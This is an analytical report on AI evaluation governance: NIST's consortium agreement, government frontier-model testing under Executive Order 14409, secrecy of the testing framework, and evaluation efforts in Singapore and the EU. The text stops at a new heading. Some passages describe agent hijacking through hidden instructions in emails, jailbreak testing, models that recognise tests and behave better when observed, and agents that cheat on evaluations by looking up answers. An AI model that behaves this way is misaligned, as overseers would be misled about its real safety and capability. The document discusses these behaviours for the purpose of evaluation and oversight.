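The agreement set a fee of $1,000 a year, whereas SEMATECH's smallest members paid at least $1 million. At that rate, 290 members would contribute $290,000 a year, too little to fund much research or for any member to gain leverage by threatening to stop paying. NIST needs staff time, data and access to models from members, and if a frontier developer withdrew these, they would be much harder to replace than its fee.

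NIST has final authority over the consortium's working groups and decisions. Members can propose and argue, but they don't have the board seats that let SEMATECH's members choose its projects. This is the agreement's strongest protection against companies choosing what to measure, but it doesn't stop NIST's superiors from changing the agenda without members' support.

The agreement keeps each member's proprietary information from the others. A developer can therefore tell NIST things about its models that it would never tell a competitor, which is one of the main reasons for having a government convene such a group. But other members cannot fully check any conclusion based on this information. They have to trust NIST's interpretation of it, much as critics of the pollution studies had to trust Krewski's team.

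Members may not disclose results before NIST publishes them. This usefully stops a company from advertising a flattering early score and keeping quiet about a later, worse one. But the rule also covers a university group that finds a serious fault in a test. If NIST is slow to publish, or never does, the group appears to have no clear way to release its finding. The Health Effects Institute also controls when its studies appear, but it publishes them whatever they show.

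A 30-day review for proprietary content takes place before publication. This is a good clause because it limits the grounds and time for objections. A company can ask NIST to remove a trade secret, but it cannot delay a report indefinitely over an embarrassing conclusion. But the deadline applies only to the review, so it doesn't oblige NIST to publish when the 30 days end.

The consortium's agreement puts inventions in the public domain. SEMATECH at first kept its knowledge for its members, but free use suits this consortium better because a test method is more useful when everyone uses the same one. The clause may, however, discourage companies from bringing their best methods, since competitors could use them too.

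Finally, NIST can remove a member that refuses an amendment. An organisation that joined in 2024 to work on fairness received a new agreement a year later that no longer mentioned fairness, and NIST could remove it for declining to sign. A government convener needs some way to update a contract with hundreds of parties, but this clause means that members cannot hold NIST to the purposes for which they joined.

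Under these terms, companies supply knowledge and models and a public agency makes the decisions, which is close to what a sceptic about company influence would ask for.

### Clause 4.6 and dangerous capabilities

Clause 4.6 excludes results on specific models that raise national security concerns. For example, members can develop tests for whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, but a finding that a particular model does help would presumably fall outside their work, because publishing it would tell people with bad intentions which model to use.

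The consortium also had a working group on dangerous capabilities, and it is hard to develop a test without seeing its results. Suppose one model scores 30 percent on a set of biology questions and another scores 70 percent. To judge whether the test is valid, the group would want to know whether the second model gives a novice more help in a laboratory. If the group cannot see the scores because they concern named models and a security risk, it cannot investigate, and it may recommend a test that measures textbook knowledge instead of dangerous capability. The microarray project used controls to detect faulty methods, which a group cannot do if it never sees results.

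The group could get round this by developing methods on harmless tasks that need similar skills, or on old models whose abilities no longer worry anyone, although neither guarantees that the test will work on the newest models. The government could also give sensitive results to a smaller group of vetted experts, as NIST seems to have chosen to do in 2026. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), an automated summary of the official notice, mentions separate research groups for national security work, with extra security requirements and membership at NIST's sole discretion. These groups would let some outsiders check dangerous-capability tests, but only people NIST had chosen.

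The government tests frontier models outside the consortium, through its centre for AI testing, which is also part of NIST. Separate agreements with frontier developers give the centre access to models before release. A company can therefore belong to the consortium without submitting a model for government testing.

### The terms since 2026

Under the amended agreement, members may make only one public statement about the consortium, worded by NIST. A member may say that it is collaborating with NIST to establish a new measurement science for "innovative and secure development and use of AI". The statement includes a disclaimer that NIST "does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium" and does not endorse any. NIST says it will take action against members that go further, though they may repost NIST's announcements.

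A strict rule is partly justified because the consortium has nearly 200 members, and at least one would probably be tempted to present membership as proof that its products are safe. NIST's wording prevents that. TREC also restricts what participants may say about their results, but its rules limit advertising, while a ban on all further statements would also stop a member from complaining that the consortium had shelved its work.

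Members must also get clearance for opinion pieces. They must send the draft to the consortium's staff, who coordinate with NIST's public affairs office to "review and clear the request". The FAQs don't define which pieces need clearance, and they list no grounds for refusal and no deadline for an answer. NIST might use the process only to correct mistakes, but a university researcher who wants to criticise the consortium in a newspaper would still have to show the article to the consortium's staff first.

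NIST's page for applicants, updated in October 2026, says that members will receive the complete list of activities, with goals and outcomes, while outsiders get examples. In 2023 NIST wrote that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent and provide a hub for interested parties". The new page still mentions a hub but omits the words "open and transparent".

The same page shows how the subject has changed. NIST has dropped seven of the 17 kinds of expertise it wanted in 2023: safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, red-teaming, human-AI teaming, socio-technical methods and fairness. It has added security vulnerabilities and kept the rest, including measurement, explainability, psychometrics and economic analysis. The page also describes a measurement science for "super intelligence", which is the term that agencies were ordered to use for AI in September 2026 and doesn't refer to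 a new kind of system.

### The six task groups

NIST gave the consortium six task groups in May 2026.

1. One works on a draft standard for testing and evaluating AI systems.
2. One develops ways of annotating AI output for ARIA, NIST's programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI.
3. One identifies gaps and open questions in evaluation science.
4. One, called BENGAL, works with IARPA, the research funding agency of the US intelligence services, on bias and other weaknesses of generative AI.
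5. One writes templates for documenting datasets, models, systems and tests.
6. One restarts the earlier group on chemical and biological security.

The third group has the broadest scientific task. The field needs this work, since few of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed reported any uncertainty. But the group is assigned only to list and rank problems, so others will have to solve them.

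The second group is building on a small pilot. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven AI applications to the ARIA pilot. That is enough to find out whether a procedure works, but not how well it would distinguish good systems from bad ones across a whole industry.

BENGAL aims to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence, and it covers misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. An intelligence agency that relies on a model has good reason to want the model's faults found, but less reason to want them published. The history of Dual EC makes this a fair concern, although nothing suggests that IARPA has tried to weaken a test.

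### What the consortium has produced

Shortly after the renaming, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Several documents are connected with the consortium, but others wrote most of them.

The best known is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a profile of generative AI risks published in July 2024 as a companion to its general framework for managing AI risk. It describes 12 risks, from help with weapons to confidently stated falsehoods, and suggests ways to reduce them. The acknowledgements credit eight named NIST staff members and guest researchers, along with the Generative AI Public Working Group, a body separate from the consortium that NIST described as open and transparent. NIST mentions the consortium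 only in a general description of its AI work. Some consortium members may have sent comments, but the document is poor evidence of what the consortium can do.

The members made their own contribution afterwards, at the December 2024 meeting, where they presented findings on a voluntary reporting template, a form on which organisations could share how they managed the risks in the profile. A standard form could be useful because it would let outsiders compare companies' precautions. NIST did not name the authors when it described the meeting. It doesn't appear to have published the template, and there is no public record of any organisation completing one.

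Members also presented "key takeaways" from the chemical and biological work on assessing what models can do, working out how someone might misuse them, and designing the evaluations. NIST again named no authors, and no text of the takeaways seems to be public. Some of the content may have been too sensitive to release, but that would not explain why NIST published no general account of the methods. Without one, people outside the group had no basis for using or criticising them.

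This gap matters because the subject changes quickly. NIST's 2024 profile cited research finding that the language models of the time gave "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries" to someone planning a biological attack. Models have become far more capable since, and evaluators needed methods that could keep up while the consortium's group on the subject was inactive.

At the same meeting, members assessed the difficulties of protecting models from deliberate misuse. This work, too, is public only as a sentence or two in NIST's announcement.

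The "zero drafts" are easier to trace. A zero draft is a full preliminary text that NIST gives to a private standards organisation as a starting point for its committee. NIST asks the public which subjects to cover, then publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a draft and revises it before submitting it. NIST calls the drafts "stakeholder-driven" but adds that "ultimately they will be NIST proposals". The standards organisation can change them.

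NIST released the first full draft in July 2026. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) sets out what developers should or could tell the public about their models and datasets. NIST took comments until 16 September and placed them on the public record. The second draft, on testing, was still an outline in July. It will offer a general framework and will not focus on specific methods, so laboratories won't learn from it how to measure a particular capability.

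Two of the consortium's task groups now cover the same two subjects. But NIST started the project's web page in March 2025, more than a year before it announced those groups, and the page describes the whole process without mentioning the consortium. The authors come from a small group. Jesse Dunietz also worked on the 2024 risk profile, and Razvan Amironesei worked on the ARIA pilot. Neither draft is a standard yet, so nobody can comply with one, and NIST has not announced submitting either to a standards organisation.

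The most open of these projects, the risk profile and the zero drafts, have produced texts anyone can read, but the work NIST attributes specifically to consortium members has produced no public texts. NIST may have learned a good deal from members in private and used it elsewhere. That would be a benefit, but it would not make the consortium's science trustworthy to outsiders, who have no results to examine.

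### Company influence and government direction

Critics who suspect company influence can point out that companies and their associations make up three-fifths of the consortium's members. NIST's stated aims for the consortium also suit the companies. In May 2026 it said the consortium would focus on, among other things, building an "AI evaluation ecosystem" and promoting the use of American AI technology. The second aim gives the consortium a reason to be uncomfortable when a test shows that an American product works badly.

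That falls short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, and there is no public evidence that a company blocked a test, softened a benchmark or delayed a report. This lack of evidence is less reassuring because the consortium has produced very little work in which such influence could show, and there are no minutes, which would reveal influence over the agenda.

The evidence of government direction is much stronger, because NIST states it openly. It founded the consortium in 2023 to support President Biden's executive order. In its later notice, NIST (2026) based the changes partly on President Trump's order of January 2025 and on the AI Action Plan, which it said mandated the new work. On its page for applicants, NIST warns that activities may change with "current NIST and U.S. Government priorities". The Action Plan also tells NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity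 and climate change from its risk framework.

Elected governments are entitled to set priorities for their agencies, as the Biden administration also did, and not every such change is capture. New priorities harm measurement when they change faster than the science can, or when they determine which findings may appear. Priorities have already changed too fast for the science. The consortium began work in early 2024 and had an amended purpose by March 2025 and another amendment in 2026, with a long quiet period in between. Cholesterol testing, by contrast, became reliable because NIST kept recertifying one powder for decades, under presidents of both parties.

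On present evidence, government direction is a larger threat to this consortium than company influence. The two could also reinforce each other, since officials who want American AI to succeed abroad may drop a subject that companies dislike without any company asking.

### Two readings of the missing word

The National (2026) connected the removal of "safety" from the consortium's name with the 2024 Republican platform, which promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" AI order, which it said held back innovation. FedScoop likewise described the change as part of a trend away from safety that began when the administration renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute in 2025. On this reading, the consortium's name changed because its purpose changed. The removal of fairness and red-teaming from the list of expertise supports this view, since economic growth could have been added without removing them.

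NIST says that the consortium's goals have expanded and that much of its earlier work will continue, and there is some evidence for this too. NIST is restarting the group on chemical and biological security, which deals with some of the most serious dangers in the original programme, and BENGAL will study bias and misinformation despite the Action Plan's instructions about the risk framework. PolicyRisk's summary of the 2026 notice also lists authenticating digital content as a focus area, although NIST had dropped that subject the year before. There is also a scientific case for a neutral name, because a good test of what a model can do is useful to people on both sides of the argument about AI policy.

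Both readings are partly right. Weapons and security remain on the agenda, but unfair treatment and wider effects on society are a smaller part of it than in 2023. The name is weak evidence of whether NIST still takes safety seriously. A published method for testing biological risk, detailed enough for critics to challenge, would be much better evidence that it does.

### The 2026 antitrust suit

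Rival developers have a further reason to be careful about what they discuss. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, all of which belong to the consortium. The subscribers allege, according to the Associated Press, that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slowing down AI development.

The allegation concerns the pace of development, not shared test methods. Two companies can agree on how to count a model's successful break-ins to a simulated computer network without agreeing to sell less of anything. If they also agree not to release any model that succeeds more than half the time, they have limited what each can sell, and a plaintiff could describe that as a restraint on competition, however good the reason. But a test of dangerous capabilities is useful largely because someone acts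 on the result, and the suit puts pressure on agreements between companies to do so.

NIST's rules offer some protection. The agreement keeps proprietary information away from competitors, and NIST makes the final decisions instead of leaving them to a vote of rivals. If a public agency recommends a threshold and each company decides separately whether to follow it, the companies have made no agreement with one another. But an invitation from a federal agency doesn't exempt them from antitrust law. The 1984 Act that helped SEMATECH limits the damages for registered joint research, but a shared promise to delay products would be hard to classify as research.

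The companies disagree about how much this matters. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could tell companies, for example, that they may compare test designs and error rates but should not discuss release dates.

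Whatever the court decides, cautious lawyers may advise companies to say less in meetings, which would hurt a consortium that depends on what its members know. Public agendas and minutes would help, because a company could use them to show that it had discussed only methods. Under the present terms, a member accused of collusion would have no public minutes to cite and could say nothing about the consortium beyond the one statement NIST allows.

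## Government tests of frontier models outside the consortium

Government scientists test frontier models (the most capable general AI models at a given time) outside the consortium, because clause 4.6 keeps sensitive results on specific models out of it. A small NIST centre does much of this work. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Since June 2026 the NSA has led the work of judging how well models can hack. Its verdict can affect who gets a new model first, a power the consortium has never had.

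### Access in exchange for confidentiality

Anthropic and OpenAI made testing agreements with the centre in 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

According to NIST's March 2026 slides, CAISI can examine models before and after release, and developers waive their terms of service so that its staff can try to jailbreak the models (get around their safeguards). CAISI shares the results confidentially so that developers can fix weaknesses. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to let the government test their models, but customers may never hear about a weakness, and NIST mentions no duty to publish one that a developer leaves unfixed.

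CAISI also has access to private benchmarks through contracts with research groups such as METR, RAND and SecureBio. Under another agreement, it helps the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI before purchase. The government is a customer in this arrangement, as SEMATECH's members were.

CAISI chairs a taskforce on dangerous capabilities called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). Its members come from the NSA, the National Institutes of Health, and the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. They contribute expertise that a measurement agency lacks. The taskforce shares its findings with security agencies that can use them, but not with the public.

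The centre has also worked with Britain's AI Security Institute. NIST lists a joint test of an unreleased model during the centre's first period and another joint exercise under the CAISI name. Joint work can show whether two public bodies get the same results from the same model, much as MAQC compared laboratories' results from the same RNA.

### Published reports on Chinese models

CAISI has published assessments of several Chinese models, including DeepSeek's in September 2025 and May 2026, and later Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. In these assessments, CAISI compares the models' abilities with those of American models and looks for security flaws.

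In one of its security tests, CAISI tries to hijack agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using other software. An attacker can do this by hiding instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. NIST explains that ordinary security benchmarks often overestimate robustness, because real attackers adapt when an attack fails. CAISI built a copy of an office software suite and filled it with thousands of realistic files. An automated system then searches for attacks by repeatedly varying those that work best, and measures how much effort it takes to break each model. By this measure, Chinese models were much more vulnerable than American ones.

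The government has a stake in that result. The centre's priorities include supporting the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, and the Action Plan directs NIST to publish, "as appropriate", evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists another aim, to ensure American "dominance" of international standards.

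CAISI also has an innocent reason to publish more about Chinese models. These models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so CAISI doesn't need permission to test them. Outsiders can repeat the tests too, which makes a biased result easier to expose. They can't repeat tests of an American model kept on its owner's servers.

### Documents on method

The centre publishes test results and draft guidance on how to test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced one such draft, AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmarks and aims to make tests more valid, transparent and reproducible. NIST took public comments on the draft until 31 March 2026.

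A companion paper on statistics, AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all the similar questions that the benchmark represents. Suppose a model gets the same 70 of 100 questions right every time. Its accuracy on those 100 questions is exactly 70 percent. If they are a random sample from a larger set, its estimated accuracy on the whole set has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. A company that reports 70 percent without a margin is reporting only the accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, but most readers want to know the accuracy on the larger set.

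According to ExecutiveGov, the paper recommends generalized linear mixed models, which can estimate uncertainty more precisely if the analyst specifies them correctly. In a simple version,

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b

where p is the probability of a right answer, a is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If a exceeds b by 1, the model has a 73 percent chance of answering correctly. If b exceeds a by 1, it has a 27 percent chance. Separating ability from difficulty also helps testers find questions that are faulty or too easy to be informative.

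Neither document covers uplift, the improvement in people's performance when they have AI. On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on this subject, SP 2400-801.

The usual way to measure uplift is to randomly assign people to work with or without the model. Suppose 10 of 50 people succeed with it and 5 of 50 without it. The uplift is 10 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 14 points, so the model might make no difference or raise success by more than 20 points. With 200 people in each group, the margin falls to about 7 points. Such trials are slow and expensive, and a developer may release a better model before the trial ends.

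Anyone, including people outside the consortium, can comment on the uplift draft until 22 February 2027. They can challenge the method, but they can challenge its use on a particular model only if the government also publishes the results.

### An order for classified tests

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic limited access to selected partners, and federal agencies rushed to get it, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

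President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to set up the following arrangements.

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
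2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Developers can decline to take part, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. PBS News reported that the White House said at the time that it was not overseeing all new models. The order also covers only hacking, so a model would not qualify because it could help someone make a pathogen.

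NIST is one of several bodies that the three agencies consult. The order provides that "such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", which could mean setting the threshold, judging individual models, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) assumes both and objects that the director sets the standard and also judges whether a model meets it. No outsider could catch a mistake in this process.

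The NSA is well qualified to judge hacking. It also breaks into foreign systems, so it could benefit from a month's early use of a model that finds unknown flaws. The order allows for restrictions on how the government uses a model, but the public can't read them. Nothing suggests that the agency has misused a model or distorted a test, but Dual EC gives outsiders reason to want more than its assurances.

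### The framework nobody outside can read

The voluntary framework was ready by the August deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, so many people expected the White House to publish the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

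Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration had no plans to publish its framework. Only a handful of companies attended the briefing, and smaller developers feared that government approval would entrench the large ones. The framework reportedly applies only to closed models. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) also reports that the White House excluded open-weight models from the voluntary testing. This gap is odd because a developer can't take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

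Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework. The Center for Democracy and Technology helped lead the effort, and the National Fair Housing Alliance signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Both belong to NIST's consortium, but membership had evidently not given them access to the rules for the government's most important tests.

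The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The group's article *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. The order does not give the government that power, but a company may hesitate to refuse an administration that is also a customer. Earlier in 2026, the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose" (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*).

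*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), subtitled "Very partly", reports that the government released 132 pages of records in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused to produce the key documents at the end of October, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy the month before. The fullest account of the refusal is *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the small news blog Bot Mutiny.

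| Withheld records | Pages |
|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 |

The government said that disclosing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security" and withheld it partly under the exemption for national security secrets, which applies to classified information. Using this exemption seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August, unless the document has classified passages or somebody classified it later. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November.

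### Did the centre stop publishing?

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June 2026 that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Gizmodo's summary names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, among the officials who gave the instruction. On 26 June, Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He argued that publishing findings helps the whole research field and that CAISI and the NSA could work together.

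In November the Associated Press also reported that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", in a story ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). NIST's list shows that this is too broad. The centre published assessments of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released a week after the Journal's report, and GLM-5.3, released in August. The uplift draft appeared after the AP story. Any halt was therefore partial or temporary, but most of the later publications concern methods or Chinese models, so limits on results for American models could still be in place.

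The centre's independence is also in doubt. It has no permanent leader, and its officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The previous month, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre. Closer White House involvement may improve coordination with the security agencies, but it also brings politically awkward results closer to people with a reason to delay them.

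### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better in tests than in ordinary use. If a newer model misbehaves less often in tests, the results alone don't show whether its behaviour has improved or it has become better at recognising tests.

A simple formula shows the problem. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate r in ordinary use, recognises a share q of tests, and never misbehaves when it recognises one. Testers will then measure

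measured rate = (1 − q) × r

If r is 10 percent and the model recognises half the tests, the measured rate is 5 percent. A newer model that recognises 90 percent of tests will have a measured rate of 1 percent and look five times safer, even though its r is the same.

Running more of the same tests doesn't help, because it only makes a wrong estimate more precise. A model's remarks about being tested are an imperfect measure of q, since it may recognise a test without mentioning it. Testers can make their scenarios more like ordinary use, for example by including realistic files like those in CAISI's copy of an office suite, but they can't be sure that a model won't recognise the test.

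Models can also exploit the way a test is scored, and NIST has published research on how AI agents cheat on evaluations. An agent asked to find a flaw in a program might, for example, search for a published answer and pass without showing the skill the test was meant to measure. Testers can catch some of this by reading records of what the agent did, but a long task may produce more than people can read.

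Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, while recognising a test can make it look safer. Both can happen without company interference, so a public agency that keeps its questions secret can still get the wrong result. Outsiders need to see how testers checked for these behaviours, because the final score doesn't show whether they occurred.

### How much secrecy is justified?

The government has a reasonable argument for secrecy.

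1. A good test of hacking contains tasks and methods that could help attackers.
2. Developers who know the tasks or the threshold can tune their models to them.
3. Companies will reveal more about their models if the government keeps it confidential.
4. Therefore the government should keep its tests and its dealings with companies secret.

Premise 1 is strong, but it covers only the technical content. An attacker learns very little about how to break into anything from a success rate and its margin of error.

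Premise 2 is plausible, since a company might train a model to score just below a known threshold. Philip Morris made a similar objection to broad bands for tar. But an honest developer can't plan for a secret threshold, and if officials moved it to help a favoured company, outsiders wouldn't know.

Premise 3 supports protecting trade secrets and perhaps the customer lists in the withheld messages, but it gives little support for withholding the framework's general rules. A developer's rivals gain nothing from learning how long the government may keep a model or what officials may do with it.

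The main argument against secrecy is that it makes errors harder to find and correct. The genomics consortia found mistakes because outsiders could reanalyse the data. Dual EC stayed in use even after outsiders had identified its weakness, partly because nobody could see what the NSA knew. Critics have even less information about a classified benchmark. Some could check it if they had security clearances, and the Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres do this. These centres don't depend on developers' money, but they already work with the agencies whose tests they would be checking.

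Redaction would limit what these assessors could tell the public. If an assessor publishes its conclusion without the evidence, readers can't check it. The assessor should at least be free to say whether the redacted evidence made it more or less confident. Otherwise it may endorse a public report that it knows is misleading.

The tasks and the details of successful attacks should therefore stay secret. The rules, the list of participants and summary results with their uncertainty could mostly be public. The hardest case is a finding that a released model is dangerous, because users need a warning, but people who want to misuse the model would also learn from it. Delaying the warning briefly while the developer fixes the fault is easier to justify than never giving it.

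### The five questions

The administration sets CAISSI's agenda, and three security agencies choose what the classified hacking tests measure. The largest developers commented on the framework, but there is no public evidence that they chose any test questions. Political direction is easier to document than company influence, both in these tests and in the consortium.

Government staff run the tests on models that companies supply. This keeps the test questions more secure than company self-testing does, but a model that recognises the test could still skew the result.

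CAISSI's agreements keep results confidential, and the order lets the agencies share assessments of models' hacking ability "as appropriate". No public rule sets a deadline for CAISSI or the agencies to publish. If the Journal's account is right, the White House can also block reports that the centre's scientists are ready to release.

Taxpayers fund the centre, but it depends on companies for access to their models. Companies can withdraw this access because the agreements are voluntary, which gives the centre some reason to avoid embarrassing them.

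Anyone with enough computing power can check CAISSI's reports on open-weight Chinese models. Outsiders who want to check tests of closed American models depend on what the developer and the government choose to reveal. Executive Order 14409 does not give any outside body the right to check the classified tests.

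## AI evaluation groups convened in Europe and Asia

Governments in Europe and Asia have involved companies and outside testers in AI evaluation. Singapore has paired companies that use AI with firms that specialize in testing it. The EU has asked companies to help write the rules and standards that regulators will use to judge them. A network of government AI institutes has run shared tests in several countries and consulted industry about testing methods.

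### Singapore: testers paired with users

The AI Verify Foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency that regulates and promotes Singapore's technology and media industries. Some of its members pay fees. In February 2025 the foundation and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, in which specialist firms tested AI applications that other companies were using or about to use.

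The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* sets out the ground rules. Each application had to contain at least one large language model or similar model and be more than a demonstration. The testers had to examine how the whole application behaved, not just the model inside it or the company's paperwork. They also had to come from outside the organisation that had built or deployed the application.

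The foundation tested applications because they can fail in ways that a model test would miss. An application may look up a customer's records, pass them to a model, check the answer and send an email. If a task has five such steps, and each independently works 98 percent of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 90 percent of the time (0.98⁵). The tolerable failure rate also depends on the use. The AI Verify Foundation says a clinical application, for example, needs to be more reliable than a customer service chatbot.

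The pilot matched 17 companies with 16 testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. TechNode Global, a trade publication, reports that the companies came from ten industries, including finance and healthcare. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*, the foundation published its main report and 17 case studies on 29 May 2025, less than four months after the launch. That is much faster than the Health Effects Institute publishes, and fast enough for the findings to be useful while the applications were still current.

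One finding, reported by Singapore's economic development agency (EDB), was that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. This makes it harder to test thousands of applications cheaply. It also supports the case for including companies, since the people who can recognize a wrong answer in a bank or a hospital usually work there.

Seventeen applications are too few to show how often such systems fail, and the pilot could not rank them because each pair worked on a different one. The rule about outside testers does not guarantee independence, because a testing firm that hopes to be hired again has a reason to please its client. The foundation wants the pilot to lead to a market for such testing and perhaps to accreditation, which could help if the accrediting body checked the testers' work. IMDA also has an interest in the outcome, because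 it wants companies to adopt AI widely and reassuring tests would help with that.

IMDA drew on the results for a starter kit of voluntary guidelines, which at first covered four risks: false statements, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that the findings would also inform its open-source testing software and that the first members of another cohort had already joined.

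### The EU's code for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, the Act left much of the detail to a code of practice, a voluntary document that helps developers comply. The code identifies the risks that developers should test for, so anyone who influences that list influences what developers measure.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 13 outside experts to write the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and to serve as chairs and vice-chairs of its four working groups. The third draft (European Commission, 2025) lists independence, including the absence of financial interests, among the criteria for choosing them. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting in September 2024. An initial consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and 336 responses.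 According to a closing message to participants, reproduced by the picture agencies' association CEPIC, the process involved more than 1,400 stakeholders and 18 meetings open to every category of participant.

Companies that develop general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, and the German group LobbyControl argue in *Coded for Privileged Access* that these workshops gave the developers a structural advantage. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations had no access, and sources told the campaigners that the organisers promised to circulate the minutes but did not. In the general meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand and voted on them, but could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the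 third draft, and one participant says officials told them then that only minor changes were possible.

Google made the opposite complaint in January 2025, telling the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did outnumber developers, but a company needs fewer people when it can question the chairs in a small meeting than when it must win an online vote.

*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that a European Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". The claim about channels is hard to accept, because the Commission had itself announced that developers would be invited to "special workshops" in addition to the plenary. Elsewhere the Commission offered a better defence, that developers were the code's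 "main addressees". The chairs did need to know whether a proposed test was feasible, and only developers could tell them much about unreleased models. That is a good reason to hold the workshops, but it does not justify keeping the minutes from everyone else.

The campaigners' best evidence that access affected the code's content is its treatment of discrimination. The second draft divided risks into systemic ones, which developers had to assess, and others, which they only had to consider. Google and Microsoft argued in lobbying papers, in identical wording, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" belonged in the second group, and the third draft put it there. This sequence doesn't prove that private access caused the change, because the chairs may simply have agreed with the companies' legal argument that the code went further than the Act.

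The Commission had also hired three consultancies and research groups to help run the process. According to the campaigners' sources, they reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. One of them, Wavestone, had received a partner award from Microsoft. Google, Meta and Microsoft were fee-paying members of another, the Centre for European Policy Studies. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. Still, people who summarise more than a thousand comments have some control over what the chairs notice.

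In a further complaint, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as it finished the text. The experts delivered the final code in July 2025. According to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the legal duties applied from August 2025, and the Commission was to start enforcing them in August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones. It is therefore too early to judge the code by the results of enforcement.

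### JTC 21: standards with legal force

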